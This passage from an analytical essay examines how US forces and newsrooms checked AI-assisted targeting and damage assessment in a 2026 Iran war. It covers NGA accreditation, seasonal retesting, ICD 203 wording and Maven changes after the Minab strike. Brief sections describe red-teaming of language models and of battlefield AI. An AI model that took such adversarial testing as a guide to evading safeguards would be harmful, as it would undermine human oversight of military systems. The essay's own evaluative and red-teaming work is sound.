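Washington's reason was that Iran might use the images to choose targets. By late April, strikes on bases in the region had killed seven American service members. Critics doubt that the restrictions helped much. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) shows that public mapping platforms already reveal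 detailed and potentially sensitive information about the bases.

Recent satellite images have some military value because, unlike old maps, they can show where an aircraft is parked today. But that value fades quickly once, as Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put it, "we move things around". A collapsed barracks looks much the same a month later, so a delay of a few weeks would protect aircraft and mobile launchers while hindering damage checks less than an open-ended ban. It would do less to protect fixed buildings, although Iran already knew where those were.

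A shortage of images also makes checks less independent, because more newsrooms rely on the same images and often on the same people to interpret them. Sam Lair, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, identified the radar damage for ABC News and later reviewed The Washington Post's count. The two results are therefore not fully independent, though this is no reason to doubt either. Thompson encountered a cruder form of this problem on 3 March, when a news search for the destroyed radar returned many articles that all repeated the Revolutionary Guards' announcement.

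BBC Verify's later count used images from several international providers and found at least 20 damaged American sites in eight countries, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*. Using more than one provider protects against a doctored or mislabelled image from any single source, but less against misreading the images, such as mistaking a scorched roof for a destroyed building.

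## Accreditation, confidence language and red teams in US defence

Most American military imagery is secret, so newsrooms can't check it as they could the public pictures from the Iran war, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies have to catch errors themselves. They test models, set rules for the wording of reports and assign people to argue against a judgement. Most of these checks concern target identification or intelligence reporting, but errors in damage assessment can come from the same kinds of model and reach commanders through the same kinds of report. Defense One quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to assess battle damage in Iran "at speeds not previously possible".

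### How NGA accredits a model

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery for the Pentagon and other parts of the government, often to support targeting. In August 2024 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a pilot programme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes the aim as a new government standard for assessing how robust and reliable computer vision models are.

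According to NGA (2024), accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This describes an audit of how a team builds and tests its model, which might cover where the training images came from, who labelled them and whether the test included places the model had never seen. A team with a mediocre detector could pass if it had measured the detector's faults honestly, and users would at least know those faults. SpaceNews reported that the programme would also produce guidelines for evaluating accuracy. But NGA's announcement gives no pass mark, maximum false-positive rate or list of test regions, so outsiders cannot tell what accreditation guarantees about a particular detector.

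Any accuracy test also depends on the labels it treats as correct. Federal News Network (2024) reported that NGA was about to open a $700 million competition for data labelling. More labels will help, but the hurricane audit by Manzini and colleagues found that satellite and drone labels disagreed for at least 29% of buildings. If NGA's labellers see only satellite images, accreditation could reward a detector for repeating their mistakes.

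NGA also created a training course for people who develop or use its AI, and asks those who take the certification to sign a pledge to do so responsibly. Asking trainees to review a set of images with known errors would show whether they can recognise a false detection, which a pledge does not.

By May 2026 NGA had invited companies to take part. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), a reposted SpaceNews article, describes a 90-day process to validate companies' algorithms. Accreditation could help firms win contracts because buyers would consider their models vetted for operational use. But 90 days of new images cover only one season. NGA could use archived images to test models on other seasons, but it would still have to decide when an updated model needs retesting.

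### Why a detector needs retesting in a new place or season

A detector learns what damage looks like against a particular background. Flat concrete roofs collapse differently from pitched metal ones, and mud-brick rubble may be the same colour as the ground. Snow can hide debris. Shadows change with both season and latitude. A wall of height h casts a shadow on level ground of length

h / tan(e),

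where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. In Kharkiv, the noon sun stands about 63 degrees high in June and 17 degrees in December. The shadow of a ten-metre wall therefore grows from about five metres to 33. In Minab, much further south, the December shadow is about 12 metres long. A detector trained on summer images may never have seen a dark patch as large as the one in Kharkiv in December, and could mistake it for a hole or a burn mark.

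Suppose that in July a detector finds 90% of destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 2% of intact ones. In a town with 100 destroyed and 900 intact buildings, it flags 90 destroyed and 18 intact buildings, so 83% of its flags are right. If January shadows raise the false-positive rate to 10%, it flags 90 destroyed and 90 intact buildings, so only half its flags are right. Correcting for the base rate would not help, because the proportion of destroyed buildings has not changed. The team has to measure the false-positive rate again on January images.

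Part of that retest is easy because intact buildings are plentiful before a war. A detector that raises no false alarms on 150 of them probably has a false-positive rate below 2% in those conditions. Recall is harder to measure because it requires images of local buildings that weapons have destroyed. There may be none before the war starts, so the detector's recall could still be unknown when it begins.

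A legal essay in Völkerrechtsblog on the Minab strike argues that when armed forces use AI decision-support systems in targeting, their duty to verify targets must include measures to ensure the systems are accurate and reliable. On that view, using a detector in winter after testing it only in summer could be a legal failure as well as a technical one.

### Labels on machine-made products

In June 2025 NGA introduced standardised disclosures for AI-generated products, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense reported that month that some of these products reached users with "no human hands" involved in making them. With a disclosure, readers can see that a product is not an analyst's work. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship's cargo did not know this about it, but NGA's rule covers only NGA's products, and that report came from special operations.

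Labelling a product as machine-made does not show how reliable the product is. A count of aircraft on a clear runway and a claim about a roof under smoke could have the same label, although the first is much safer to rely on. A more useful label would include the model's name, the time of the image, and whether NGA had tested the model in that region and season.

### Likelihood and confidence under ICD 203

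Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2015, sets standards for American intelligence analysis. It requires analysts to explain how uncertain their main judgements are and to separate evidence from assumptions. It also pairs words for likelihood with ranges of probability:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
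| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes the basis for a judgement, including the amount and quality of the evidence, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have high confidence that the next toss has a roughly even chance of coming up heads. An analyst may think a bridge has very likely fallen but have low confidence in that estimate because the only evidence is one blurred photograph. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

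The dispute over Fordow showed how easily confidence language is misread. The DIA described its early assessment as "low confidence", meaning that the evidence was thin or incomplete, not that the agency thought its conclusion was probably wrong.

A detector's score of 0.9 is a likelihood in this sense only if about 90% of similar buildings with that score turn out to be destroyed in the area where analysts are using the detector. The score is not a confidence level, because it contains no information about whether the image is recent, whether another sensor agrees or whether anyone has tested the model in that area.

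### From a score of 0.9 to a sentence

Suppose a detector gives a bombed warehouse a score of 0.9 for "roof collapsed". The analyst has a record of 40 other buildings that were bombed in the same region and season and received similar scores. Drone flights later showed that 28 of those roofs (70%) had collapsed. With only 40 cases, the true share could plausibly be between 55% and 82%, which is close to the range that ICD 203 calls "likely".

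The analyst then considers the evidence. There is one satellite image, taken two hours after the strike, and smoke covers a third of the roof. No second sensor has looked at the site. A defensible entry would read:

"The warehouse roof has likely collapsed. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one image partly covered by smoke and on a detector with a short track record in this area. We cannot yet assess whether the equipment inside still works."

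The score does not appear, because a commander who saw "0.9" beside "likely" would probably remember the number. The score can go in an attached record for specialists, along with the image and the 40 comparison cases.

The analyst can also use the entry to decide what to do next. If wrongly closing the file is four times as bad as an unnecessary restrike, closing it requires 80% confidence. At 70%, the analyst should ask for another image.

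Suppose a radar satellite passes the next day and records a strong change in the echo, which happens with 80% of collapsed roofs but only 20% of standing ones. That multiplies the odds by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, raising the probability to about 90%. The analyst can write "very likely" and, because two kinds of sensor agree, raise the confidence level to moderate. The calculation assumes that the camera and the radar do not make the same mistake. Smoke would not cause errors in both, but a collapse between the last "before" images and the strike could.

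The commander can end the assessment if the only question is whether the warehouse roof has collapsed, but if the warehouse mattered because of machines in its basement, the analyst still has no evidence about them.

Pierson's complaint that there is little doctrine for handling machine confidence scores applies to converting a score of 0.9 into a probability of 70%. ICD 203 sets out how analysts should express a probability but does not provide the local record they need to work one out.

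### Vetting and validating a target

American joint doctrine separates two checks on a proposed target. Vetting assesses whether the supporting intelligence is accurate. Validation assesses whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting comes first, so a lawyer who validates a "naval facility" is relying on someone else to have established that it is one.

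In the final recheck that Albergotti describes, reviewers request computer vision analysis only if they see an anomaly. This makes sense when specialist time is short, but it means the software is used only on cases that already look odd to a person, so an outdated record that looks normal gets no extra check. Running a random sample of the other targets through the software would show how many such records reviewers miss.

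According to Air Force Times, Maven uses Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. If the ranking and the justification rely on the same record, agreement between them shows only that the software was consistent. To learn whether the record was true, a lawyer would need the original evidence or a vetting result from someone who had examined it.

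Damage reports could go through a similar check. A second analyst would review the image, date and location without seeing the first analyst's conclusion. Another person would then decide whether the damage was enough to meet the commander's objective. This would separate the question of whether, for example, a roof has collapsed from the question of whether attacks can stop. A single status field in a database tends to merge the two.

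### Red teams for judgements

A red team that reviews judgements looks for ways a plan or conclusion could be wrong. A CIA guide from 2009 describes several methods. In devil's advocacy, one person builds the best case against the prevailing view. In a key assumptions check, the team lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the team compares several explanations and identifies which evidence would count against each.

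The strike cell in Kabul could have asked what it would expect to see if the driver of the white Corolla worked for an aid organisation. An aid worker would pick up colleagues, carry bags and stop at an office, as the driver did. In damage assessment, a red team might ask how a collapsed hangar would look if its aircraft had left the night before. If it would look the same, the image cannot show whether the aircraft were inside when the hangar was hit.

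Evidence that these methods improve accuracy is mixed. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who used no set method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in its final probabilities. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. This suggests that a damage assessment office may gain more from collecting separate estimates from several analysts than from giving one analyst a longer form. Averaging works best if the analysts have not all seen the detector's outline first.

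The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for red teams and other measures against cognitive bias in targeting, to help prevent misidentification. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the wider strategy also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. This is an informed opinion, because the programme closed before anyone could compare similar operations with and without it.

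### Red teams for models

Other red teams attack the software. In January 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office described the results of a crowdsourced exercise it had run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models on summarising medical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, which the office planned to turn into benchmark datasets for evaluating other products.

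The exercise concerned military medicine, so it provides no error rate for imagery. Its count of 800 is not an error rate for medicine either, because the participants were looking for failures and would have found more with more time. Its design could still be useful for damage assessment. The participants knew the work in which the models would be used, and an imagery analyst would likewise notice mistakes a software engineer might miss, such as a fuel bladder labelled as a crater.

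In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, launched a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). It aims to build a model red team that can assess AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions, against an opponent actively trying to make the AI fail. Earlier research on such attacks was mostly done in laboratories, and DARPA wanted to learn how much of the danger carries over to the field. DARPA does not appear to have published operational findings.

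SABER has the advantage of testing whole systems, in which a second sensor may correct a detector's mistake or a small error may grow as it passes through planning software. But a damage detector that withstood every deliberate attack in a red-team exercise could still mistake a winter shadow for a hole, so passing the exercise does not replace accreditation or retesting.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

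The most concrete changes came after the strike on the Minab school, which the target database still listed as a naval facility. According to a September 2026 Bloomberg report, summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

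The software provides an independent check only if it uses evidence from outside the target database and its copies, such as a public map or a recent image. The added open-source intelligence is therefore probably the most valuable change, because public listings identified the school at Minab. It would help less with a site that has no public record, such as a private house that a family has moved into.

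Reviewers also have to stay alert. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated records, and reviewers working alone catch half of them, leaving five. If software catches 80% and the reviewers still catch half of the rest, one remains. But reviewers who see no warning may look less carefully. If they catch only 10% of the records the software missed, about two remain, which is still better than five. With reviewers this inattentive, however, software that caught less than 44% of the outdated records would make the combination worse than the reviewers alone.

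If the software also wrongly flagged 5% of the 990 correct records, reviewers would receive about 50 false warnings along with the eight real ones. They could easily check 58 cases before a planned campaign, but they might start dismissing warnings if they saw the same proportion of false ones every day of a war.

Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. Pentagon officials say it does not select or remove targets by itself, and there is good reason to require human approval before software changes intelligence records. But a person then has to make the correction, or the wrong label remains available to other systems, as it did after an analyst flagged the school in 2019.

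The organisations that changed Maven also run it or sell it, and the summary mentions no outside test. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Palantir's focus on civilian protection as anticipating the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Palantir may well have improved the software, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. An outside team could measure the improvement by planting old records with known errors among current ones and counting how many of them Maven flags. Minab would be a poor test case because the developers already know the answer.

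Officials quoted by Bloomberg had listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike. Adding more AI is still a reasonable remedy if the new software searches for evidence against a target rather than ranking targets. It would be much less reasonable if commanders used the extra check to justify giving people less time.

### Fewer testers and more targets

The Pentagon has also cut the staff best placed to run an outside test. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that develop them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

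The armed services have their own test agencies, and NGA's accreditation programme is separate from the office. Some duplication may well have been wasteful. But a second test is valuable when the people running it have different evidence and no stake in the result, even though an accountant could record it as duplication. It is not publicly known whether the smaller office has examined the changes to Maven. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg reporting, includes staffing cuts among the causes that officials gave for the Minab strike. It mentions cuts to the civilian-protection office, not to the weapons testers, so the two reductions should not be treated as one cause.

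On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely done what their developers programmed them to do, while the people using them may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

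American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. Before the war began, six people working eight-hour days could have independently checked the first 1,000 targets in 21 working days, spending an hour on each. The pace of the strikes is therefore a weak excuse for errors in records of fixed sites that planners had known about for years. It is a more serious obstacle to checking targets found during the campaign, when there were more than 400 strikes a day and some targets could move.

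Damage assessors faced the same volume. A second look at 430 strikes a day, at 20 minutes per target, would take about 143 hours, or about 14 people working ten-hour shifts. A command without enough people could give a full second review to targets where a false report of destruction would endanger an aircrew, and to a random sample of the rest.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. The answers would be easier to judge if lawmakers knew how many of Maven's new warnings led someone to correct a record or remove a target, and how many errors people later found in targets that had passed without a warning.
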